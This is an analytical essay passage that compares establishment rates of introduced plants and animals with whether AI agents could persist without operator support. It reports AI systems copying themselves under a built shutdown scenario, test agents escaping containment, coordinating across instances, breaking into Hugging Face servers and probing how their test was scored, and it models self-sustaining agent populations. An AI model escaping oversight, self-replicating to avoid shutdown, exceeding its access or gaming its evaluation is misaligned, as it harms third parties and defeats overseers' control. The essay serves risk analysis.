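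These controls work at the scale of whole countries and states, so they can't show whether people released frogs at more suitable sites than those where stowaways arrived. A good choice of site within a country therefore remains a plausible reason why deliberate introductions establish more often.

In Abellán and colleagues' study of birds, climate match did not predict which species established, but it did predict how fast established species spread. Earlier studies of deliberate releases had often found that a similar climate helped birds establish. Abellán and colleagues suggest that the mild Iberian climate may explain part of the difference. Warmth and winter food in cities could also help birds establish despite a poor climate match, but only ten of the 26 established species first established in urban habitats. All ten were popular cage birds, so a higher number of escapes in cities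 would explain why they established there at least as well as shelter would.

Pyšek and colleagues did not include climate in their comparison, so the Czech data can't rule it out.

### Species that people choose

The high rate for releases could partly reflect a difference between trees and small weeds, because foresters, landscapers and beekeepers don't choose plants at random. About 42% of the trees and shrubs in the Czech sample were releases, compared with 4% of the other plants, so roughly 56 of the 93 released species were woody. Of the annuals, 66% were contaminants.

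By a rough calculation, if all non-woody plants naturalised at the contaminants' rate of 17%, woody plants would need a rate of about 64% to produce the 45% seen for releases. That would be remarkably high for trees and shrubs, but Pyšek and colleagues did not separate woody from other plants when they compared naturalisation rates, so their results don't exclude it.

The frog data provide a better test, because Rago and colleagues accounted for body size, clutch size, habitat and relatedness. Intention still predicted success, so these traits don't explain its effect. Other traits, such as how well a species survives handling, might explain it. The introduced frogs were also far from a random sample, since species with large bodies and wide native ranges are more likely to be introduced. The study compares frogs that people chose with frogs that had survived the pet trade or a sea voyage,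 and both groups may be hardier than frogs in general.

Human choice can also lower the chance of establishment. Among the Iberian cage birds, species caught in the wild were more likely to establish than species bred in captivity. The difference remained after Abellán and colleagues accounted for how many birds traders imported and how widely shops sold them. Captive birds often descend from a few ancestors, and over generations they may lose the ability to avoid predators and find food. The Iberian result supports the suspicion that captive breeding contributed to the Japanese quail's failure to establish in the United States.

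Studies of deliberate bird releases had also suggested that species with large brains for their size establish more often. Abellán and colleagues found no such effect, but they did find that species native to a wide range of climates established more often. The results may differ because each pathway supplies different species. Acclimatisation societies chose mainly game birds and European songbirds, while pet owners keep parrots and finches.

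### Species that travel with people

Accidental transport should favour species that already live in fields, towns and warehouses. The Catalan plants fit this description, since accidental arrivals tended to come from a wider range of native climates than garden plants, and 18 of the 30 were annuals. They also outnumbered garden plants on cropland and urban land, but we can't tell from the survey whether this was because they suited such places or because their seeds landed there more often.

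Among frogs, this selection was so strong that Rago and colleagues could not tell whether species that can live in artificial habitats establish more often. Nearly all the species introduced, whether on purpose or by accident, could live in such habitats.

This kind of selection can't explain why deliberate introductions do better, because it should raise the success rate of accidental ones. If a typical stowaway is better suited to human surroundings than a typical release, then the numbers released, their placement or their care must more than offset that advantage. The effect of releasing a given species on purpose could therefore be larger than the gap between pathways. To measure it, researchers would need cases in which people released a species on purpose and the same species also arrived by accident in similar places, with a record of how many individuals arrived each time.

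The table compares the rates for each group. It also includes the insect rates from earlier sections, which come from separate sources.

| Group | Deliberate rate | Accidental rate | Unit of count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, Czech Republic | 45% for releases, 26% for escapes | 17% for contaminants, 20% for stowaways | Species found outside cultivation | Doesn't separate the effect of pathway from that of plant type |
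| Frogs and toads, worldwide | Higher, but no separate rate reported | Lower, but no separate rate reported | One species in one jurisdiction | Cases with both kinds of arrival count as deliberate |
| Freshwater fish, worldwide | 76% if people wanted them to live wild, 57% if not | None | First introduction of a species from one country to another | No stowaways or contaminants |
| Plants, province of Barcelona | None; garden and farm plants spread about as widely as accidental arrivals | None | Species found in survey plots | Measures spread, not establishment |
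| Birds, Spain and Portugal | None | None; 26 species established, mostly cage birds | Species | No separate group of deliberate releases |
| Insects, separate sources | About 33% for insects released against pests | 12% for ants at US ports, 5% for bark and ambrosia beetles in New Zealand | Species for the accidental rates, unclear for the deliberate one | Some intercepted species may never have got loose |

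## AI agents deployed on purpose: what has been observed

An AI agent consists of a trained model, software that lets the model use tools, and the computers that run both. Its operator, usually a company, pays for the computers, gives the agent passwords and permissions, and repairs whatever breaks. An agent would count as established if it kept running after the operator withdrew access, money and maintenance, and new copies replaced those that stopped.

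An agent that a company still pays for and supervises is like a plant in a garden. Even if the company runs 10,000 copies, none of them has established.

### Counting agents

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a copy as part of a population of agents only if it is running and can help to add more. Saving a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to another disk therefore doesn't increase the population by itself, and neither does moving an agent to a different computer. An agent and the helpers it directs count as one member if they all act as a single system. The population shrinks unless new copies replace those that use up their budget, lose access to something they need, or are found and shut down.

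Whether a population of agents counts as established also depends on who adds new ones. If a company starts 1,000 agents every morning and all of them stop by evening, the number running looks stable from day to day. A casual plant persists in the same way while nearby gardens keep supplying seed.

Companies already run agents in large numbers. Crawley and Tanaka cite about 10,000 that OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands in one series of cybersecurity tests. It later searched the records of millions of training and testing runs for misbehaviour.

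These figures measure different things, just as the number of trees in a city differs from the number ever planted there. None of them counts introductions in the ecological sense, because the company meant the agents to stay on computers it controlled.

### Tests of self-replication

Agents would need to copy themselves to replace lost copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and includes results from RepliBench, the institute's set of 20 tests of the skills needed for self-replication. These include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

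The institute still thought it unlikely that these models could replicate in real-world conditions. Its tests are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. The models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and to maintain access to those computers.

An agent can therefore have a high average success rate across the stages of replication and still be unlikely to complete the whole process. Suppose replication has four stages, and an agent succeeds at them 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it gets through all four only about 7% of the time.

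Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process in a contained environment. They told 32 AI systems to create a separate, running copy of themselves on a machine the researchers had provided, and gave each system ten attempts. They credited 11 of the 32 systems (34%) with the ability. The rate per attempt must be lower, because some of the 11 usually failed. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and 70% for one with 123 billion.

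An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running and responded to queries. The copy didn't have to pay for its computer or keep running for any minimum time. The leaf beetles on watered plants in New Zealand met a similar standard.

Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions, in a scenario they built around an approaching shutdown. The AI Security Institute, whose report covers later models, wrote that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two groups may disagree only about whether behaviour is spontaneous when the scenario was designed to provoke it.

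More recent tests suggest that the later steps have become easier. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect these small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if the historical rate of improvement continues.

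Small models can run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman warn that a population spread across such devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. It might also grow slowly, taking days to double.

This is a forecast based on simplified tests, and Exame's *IA que se replica sozinha?* (2026) rightly points out that they don't show an AI spreading freely across the internet. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary computer worms already copy themselves without human help, although Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI could also work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

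### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents leaving their assigned bounds began in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. To measure what its models could do, the company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

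| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet through an internal service; a team at OpenAI notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test, but staff on call advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
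| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, stops the tests and starts containment |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from that family, which it had missed |

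*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They came from a group of roughly 1,200 that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

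The participation rate depends on which agents we count. About 58% of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, over 90% did. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and if the total was 20,000, only 3.5% took part. The counts are approximate because some records were missing and METR relied heavily on AI to sort through the rest.

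The circumstances were also unusual. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI says that agents' tendency to break into forbidden systems can fall to less than 1% of its previous level when they run with the software and instructions that customers get. That figure comes from preliminary experiments by OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards.

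The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents might be responsible until a week after the break-in ended.

The incident provides much less evidence that agents could last without support, because OpenAI was running the models the whole time. It also supplied the newcomers by launching further batches on 10 and 11 July, after which many more agents joined the group. When many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, the attack lost its main coordinators and activity fell sharply. METR attributes the fall partly to these runs ending and partly to the agents not finding what they were looking for.

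The July agents' messages and tools remained available after the agents that made them had stopped, so an observer could mistake the agents' activity for continuous survival, as with the flour beetle populations that later batches restarted. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. The later agents could continue that work only because OpenAI had started them.

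The version of the model that OpenAI missed until 29 July had not become established either. It was like a plant forgotten in a greenhouse, which may survive for a while after the owner clears out the rest but still depends on the owner's heating.

METR concluded that the attack was mainly an effort to find out how the test was scored, so that agents with impossible tasks could get a passing mark. Surviving the end of the test would not have served that purpose, so it would also be wrong to count the incident as 700 failed attempts to establish. That the agents stopped when OpenAI shut them down is weak evidence of how well they would have done if they had been trying to continue.

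### Agents that pay their own way

ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* compares the July agents with a stricter standard from a paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley. A self-sovereign agent earns money, holds it in an account only it controls, buys its own computing power and copies itself to persist. The July agents did none of this, and somebody else paid for every machine they used.

However, agents could establish without earning money, just as rats live on grain that people have bought. A population of agents that sustained itself on hijacked computers would be established. The July agents were not, because they depended on OpenAI to run the model, regardless of who paid for the other machines.

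ITWeb argues that everything a self-sovereign agent needs is already for sale, so the only obstacle left is someone deciding to buy it. The AI Security Institute looked at more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions themselves. But an agent built from purchased parts may still not earn enough to cover its costs every month while replacing copies that people shut down, and the tests described above don't measure whether it can.

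### Agents without a known operator

Agents that seem to have no operator can in fact have one. According to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, an informal group of researchers called Swarmchasers found a fleet of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. The agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use, and they tried to bypass a map service's protections against bots. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had got into private systems or were coordinating in real time. Tencent then explained that the agents were running in evaluations of other companies' models, so the fleet had an operator.

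A limited search of news from October 2026 onwards found no population of agents that had outlived its operator's support. The establishment rate could still be above zero. If someone had followed 100 abandoned populations and all had died out, we could be fairly confident that the rate was below 3%. But nobody knows how many populations have lost their support while still running. The number may be very small, because operators can switch off agents they no longer want.

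A surviving population could also go unnoticed for a time, like a beetle that arrives in a crate. Swarmchasers suspect there are more undiscovered fleets on the internet, but if these exist, someone may still be paying for them, as in the Tencent case.

### Openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. A model released this way can outlast its developer's support, because shutting down the developer's servers doesn't affect copies elsewhere. The AI Security Institute notes that developers can't fix weaknesses in these copies, since they no longer host them. It also estimates, from outside data, that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

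Open models persist because people keep copying the files, storing them and paying for computers to run them. Similarly, a popular hedge plant persists after the nursery that introduced it has closed because thousands of gardeners still grow it. Each running copy of a model normally has its own operator, even if the original developer has lost interest. A count of downloads or hosts would therefore show how widely people have spread the model, but not whether it had naturalised.

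Open weights remove one obstacle to establishment. Pan and colleagues chose mainly open models for their tests because a copied agent that relies on a closed model stops working when the provider turns off its server. An agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need that server, but it still needs a computer, electricity and some way to recover when either one fails.

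## Whether the rates for deliberate introductions apply to AI agents

Nobody has measured an establishment rate for AI agents, so a forecaster can borrow one from a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes serve as a first estimate for a new case. Deliberately introduced species are a candidate, because people moved them on purpose and some then persisted without help.

### Species as a reference class for AI

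A few writers have used species to forecast the effects of AI, mostly to estimate how much harm it might do. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the risk from AI that is more capable than humans. It includes invasive species because they suddenly bring new capabilities into an ecosystem, even if they aren't more intelligent in every way than the species already there.

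His figures for invasive mammals measure their impact on birds. He roughly estimates that each introduced predator raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and that introduced plant-eaters have no effect. These figures can't show how often introduced mammals establish lasting populations, because rats that never wiped out a bird species may still have established.

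Freitas-Groff's other figures vary widely with the choice of class, although they are all based on the same extinctions. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If the class is great apes in general, he divides this by eight, because there are eight species and he knows of no extinctions caused by the others, which gives 6%. If the class is all 450 or so primates, the figure is 0.1%.

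In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt looked for common features in past disasters, including mass deaths of humans and extinctions of other species. He lists invasive species among the causes, in a group of well-adapted organisms that copy themselves. He argues that AI shares these properties and could also learn to coordinate in larger groups than humans can. Based on the record for humans, he estimates a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population over the next 25 years, and he expects AI to add 10 percentage points.

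That 10 is a personal judgement about disasters and is unrelated to the tens rule. Steinhardt's list can't be used to estimate an establishment rate, because it starts from organisms that did great damage and leaves out those that died soon after arriving.

Others apply ecological ideas to AI without using the numbers. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, warns of "a self-replicating ecology of digital life". A limited search found nobody who had applied the tens rule to AI. The case for applying it therefore depends on how closely agents resemble the species used to calculate the rates.

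### Reasons to expect a rate above 10%

Larger releases helped many introduced species establish, including birds in New Zealand, and companies start AI agents by the thousand. But most agents never leave the computers their operator controls, so they don't count as introductions. Copies of one model also share the same abilities, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has the skills to survive without support, and that each copy of a capable model that leaves its operator's computers has a 10% chance of founding a lasting population. One such copy then has a 0.5% chance of success. A hundred copies raise the chance that at least one succeeds to almost 5%, but even a million can't raise it above 5%, the chance that the model has the necessary skills.

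Other people's servers also run much the same software as the one an agent works on, so moving to one may be like a weed spreading from one ploughed field to the next. The main difference is hardware. The most capable models need expensive chips, and the owners of those chips usually notice who is using them. Small models can run on many more machines, including household devices, but are worse at replicating.

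In the earlier example of five fenced animals, a short period of protection raised the chance of a lasting population nearly sixfold. That result assumed that the animals bred by themselves, both before and after the keepers removed the fence. A company that runs agents normally starts every new copy itself, so when it withdraws, the supply of new agents stops along with the protection. If a population starts at 1,000 agents and 10% of the remaining agents stop each week without being replaced, about four are left after a year.

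Upkeep could therefore raise the establishment rate only for agents that already copy themselves while someone supports them. For other agents, it makes the population look healthy but doesn't change what happens once the upkeep ends.

### Reasons to expect a lower rate

The acclimatisation societies wanted wild populations, whereas an AI company wants agents that do useful work and stop when told to. Freshwater fish and Czech plants both established more often when people meant them to live wild. But even the fish that weren't meant to live wild and the plants that escaped established far more than 10% of the time, so a lack of intention can't by itself bring the estimate below the tens rule's 10%.

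Some people may also want agents to persist. Someone who downloads an open model, gives it tools and tells it to survive is acting more like an acclimatisation society than a gardener.

Which agents people choose to use and copy could matter more than what the operator wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likens training to the development of a single organism, and decisions about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. If customers and regulators favour agents that stay within their permissions, companies will keep copying agents that are poorly suited to surviving without an operator. Plant breeders have similarly produced crops that depend on farmers.

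Training can also reward a model for getting round obstacles in order to score well, which may make it better at surviving if it gets loose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to get a passing mark. Selection would also change once copies were loose, because defenders would remove the conspicuous ones first, and those left would be the hardest to find.

A company that operates AI agents can stop the ones on its own computers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, whereas game agencies could not recall the 200,000 quail they had released.

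The power to shut populations down lowers the establishment rate only if the rate counts the populations that were shut down. Suppose a company shuts down 99 of every 100 populations it no longer wants, and one in five of the remainder establishes. The rate is 0.2% for all unwanted populations and 20% for those that kept running without support. Better shutdown procedures would lower the first figure without changing the second. Establishment rates for species are comparable to the second figure, because they leave out animals and plants still in cages or greenhouses.

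Agents are harder to stop once they are running on other people's machines. New Zealand's farmers never got rid of the yellowhammer because, by the time they tried, the birds were widespread and no one person controlled all the land where the birds lived.

### Reasons to doubt any rate taken from biology

Unlike a beetle that falls out of a crate, an AI agent can look for a poorly protected computer, plan its next steps and leave notes for other agents. The formula for repeated releases assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may be badly wrong for agents that learn. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if the agents learn nothing.

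The people who run the computers also learn. If they fix a weakness after each failed attempt, and each fix halves the next attempt's chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds stays below 2% no matter how often the agents try.

Steinhardt describes a similar contest between predators and prey. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve better defences and the predators' numbers usually fall when food becomes rare. Extinctions happen mainly when a predator is new to a place and has other species to eat. Software companies can respond much faster than animals evolve, but only after someone notices the problem, and owners of old devices may never install the fix. Agents could therefore do badly against a large cloud company and well on neglected home equipment, so a single rate for both would be of little use.

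An agent that copies itself exactly needs no mate and doesn't suffer from inbreeding, so one copy may be enough to start a population. But identical copies share every weakness, so a tool that detects one may detect them all, whereas a few animals in a varied population usually survive a cold winter.

A rate for agents would also go out of date. A starling released in 1890 was much the same as one released in 1850, so ecologists can combine records from different decades. But developers replace their models within months, so a rate measured on last year's agents might be a poor estimate for this year's.

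These objections are good reasons not to apply a percentage from birds or plants to AI agents. But agents that plan, copy themselves and cooperate must still add members faster than they lose them, or their population will die out.

### A population model for agents

Crawley and Tanaka built a model on this accounting in October 2026. In it, agents try to gain control of computing resources and use them to run more agents, while some agents drop out.

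The model begins with agents that don't cooperate. In each interval of time, every agent makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q. A successful attempt adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents drops out. With N agents, the expected change per interval is

N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, for example, agents must succeed more than 20% of the time. The number of agents doesn't affect this condition, because doubling the population doubles both additions and losses.

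In the second version, all the agents work together on one attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with the number of agents, and success adds κ new agents for each existing one. This could happen if the group found a way into a large computer system and every member then used it to start new copies. The expected change becomes

N[κp(N) − μ]

To work out how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Every extra step of planning multiplies the number of branches to explore. The depth that a group can search therefore grows only with the logarithm of its size. They also assume that each extra step solves a constant share of the cases that would otherwise fail. Together, these assumptions give

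p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population, at which additions exactly balance losses:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. The population needs a success rate of 20% to sustain itself. β is 0.035, so doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The critical population is about 463 agents. The table shows the calculation with κ at 0.5 and μ at 0.1.

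| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected additions | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16% | 8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 111 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

The laboratory's 16 agents would decline, but 1,000 copies of the same agent would be expected to grow in number. This is a strong Allee effect, although it comes from shared work rather than a need for mates. After seeing the 16 agents decline, the laboratory might wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any scale.

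The equation tracks averages, which leave out the effects of chance. In the row for 1,000 agents, the joint attempt fails nearly four times in five. Each failure shrinks the population by 100, and the average change is positive only because a success adds 500. A population just above the threshold could easily die out after a run of failures, as small groups of animals do.

The threshold is also extremely sensitive to its inputs. In the next table, the second and third rows show the same formula with different inputs, and the last three rows show variations that Crawley and Tanaka calculated themselves.

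| Version of the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| Original | 463 |
| The 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | About 90 |
| Agents drop out twice as fast | About 1.7 million |
| Extra agents partly duplicate each other's work | About 1,714 |
| A bottleneck limits how much the group can do | About 550 |
| Large groups get in their own way | About 761, with decline again above 2,610 |

In the version with a bottleneck, the threshold can disappear. If β is 0.0259 or lower, even a very large population declines.

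Doubling the loss rate has by far the largest effect, because cooperation helps so little in this example that only an enormous population can make up for the extra losses. Finding and stopping agents faster could therefore matter more than limiting how many agents a company runs. The model assumes that the agents never run short of computers and that the share of agents lost doesn't depend on population size. If larger populations attract more attention, the threshold would be higher than the formula implies.

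There is little evidence on β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software weaknesses. Their estimates range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the agents' reasoning effort. Across this range, the threshold in the example falls from about 1,780 to about 90. Each estimate is based on only three data points, and none of the agents in the test was trying to add members to a population. Zhan and colleagues, whom Crawley and Tanaka cite, did find that success on software tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents.

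Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and say that it does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. Their practical concern is that OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents, far fewer than the company has run at once. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment, measuring success at each size, and repeating this for every new generation of models.

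If the model is roughly right, agents have no single establishment rate. The same agents could have almost no chance of establishing in a group of 50 and a good chance in a group of 50,000. An average over past deployments would mainly reflect the size of those deployments, much as the overall rate for New Zealand's birds reflects the size of the releases.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also uses ecological theory instead of a historical rate. It derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems to show how the method could work. This approach avoids having to decide which introduced species an agent most resembles, but somebody still has to measure the quantities in the equations on real AI systems.

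### An earlier test with genetically engineered crops

Ecologists have tried to apply the record of introduced species to a new technology before. In 1993, Mark Williamson used his tens rule to think about genetically engineered organisms, and he expected most to have little ecological effect and a few to cause serious damage. He also warned that no list of traits could usefully predict which species would become weeds, and recommended field trials and monitoring. Regal (1993) discussed the same comparison in *The true meaning of 'exotic species'*.

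In a large trial already under way in Britain, Crawley, Brown and colleagues (2001) grew engineered and conventional versions of oilseed rape, potato, maize and sugar beet in 12 habitats in Cornwall, Berkshire and Sutherland. (This is the ecologist Michael Crawley, not Erin Crawley of the agent model.) They repeated the experiment in 1990, 1991 and 1992 and monitored the plants over ten years. Each year they checked whether the sown plants had survived, whether seedlings had appeared on nearby ground, and whether the crops had returned after a disturbance.

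None of the crops, engineered or conventional, increased at any site. Native perennials crowded them out after the first year. The maize had died out by the start of the second year and the sugar beet within two years. Engineered plants never lasted significantly longer than conventional ones.

The trial, in which all four crops failed, was too small to test the tens rule's 10% establishment rate. If each crop had a 10% chance of establishing, all four would fail 66% of the time. Even with a 25% chance each, they would all fail 32% of the time.

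The crop trial was much better suited to its own question of whether engineering makes a crop more persistent than the ordinary version. A similar trial for AI could place two versions of an agent in the same closed environment, withdraw support from both and compare how long they last. This would be more informative about a particular agent than any establishment rate taken from bird introductions.

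The sea beet that Crawley and colleagues grew alongside sugar beet died out at all four of its trial sites by the end of the third year. But it survived on open ground elsewhere in Silwood Park, where nobody had sown it but potted plants had stood in 1992. The researchers took this as a warning that perennial plants can persist for a long time in very odd places.

They also warned against applying their results to other engineered traits. Their plants tolerated herbicides or resisted insects, and nobody had expected these traits to help in natural habitats. A crop engineered to survive drought would need its own trial. The headline of Lee's news report on the study, *GM crops not likely to become 'super-weeds'*, left out that limitation.

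A trial that sows a few plots of canola, a type of oilseed rape, in natural habitats doesn't reproduce the conditions the plant can meet elsewhere. *Risk assessment of outcrossing of transgenic brassica* notes that the risk from engineered canola varies with the new trait, the region and how intensively farmers grow the crop. Herbicide tolerance, for example, helps a plant only where someone sprays that herbicide. Herbicide-tolerant canola has since appeared along roads in North America, where trucks can spill seed every year. Where road crews spray the same herbicide, they kill the canola's competitors.

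Roadside canola that depends on spilled seed is a casual plant, so its presence doesn't contradict the British result. It does show that large-scale commercial use can keep a crop growing outside fields even if it would die out by itself. Widespread use of AI agents could have a similar effect if companies kept losing track of a few agents, which would replace earlier strays that had stopped running. An observer would then find stray agents every year, even though none belonged to a self-sustaining population.

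### How the choice of class changes the estimate

Critics of this kind of forecasting complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this is a real problem but thinks the exercise is still useful, because some classes are more plausible than others and because it shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. The table shows this for the establishment rates.

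| Class | Establishment rate | Closest case for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Freshwater fish that people wanted to live wild | 76% of first introductions from one country to another | Someone sets agents loose and wants them to last |
| Birds released in New Zealand | 28% of species | The same, including many small attempts |
| Czech plants that escaped from cultivation | 26% of species found in the wild | Agents already running outside their operator's control |
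| Woody plants grown in Canberra | 9% of species planted | All the kinds of agent that companies deploy and maintain |
| Ants caught at US ports | 12% of species caught | Agents that someone finds running where nobody meant to put them |
| Bark and longhorned beetles thought to travel in trade | 0.9% of the estimated number of species | The same, including agents that nobody finds |

The highest rate is more than 80 times the lowest. All the rates are per species or per first introduction, so a rate per deployment would be much lower if companies deploy each model many times.

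Garden plants seem the closest match for the agents that companies run today. People acquire both on purpose, keep them in a managed place and continually replace them, without wanting them to live wild. An important difference is that a shrub produces its own seed while its owner looks after it, whereas most agents don't copy themselves, so the 9% from Canberra is more likely to be too high than too low for these agents. This reason for a lower estimate would disappear if agents began to copy themselves during ordinary work.

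A forecaster who can't choose between the classes might average their rates. Suppose the forecaster gives released animals a weight of 10%, garden plants 60% and stowaways 30%, and uses the rates for fish, Canberra's plants and the beetles thought to travel in trade. The average is 13%, and more than half of it comes from the fish, although released animals have the smallest weight. With New Zealand's birds instead of the fish, the average falls to 8.5%. The choice of released animals therefore determines whether the estimate for AI agents is above or below the tens rule.
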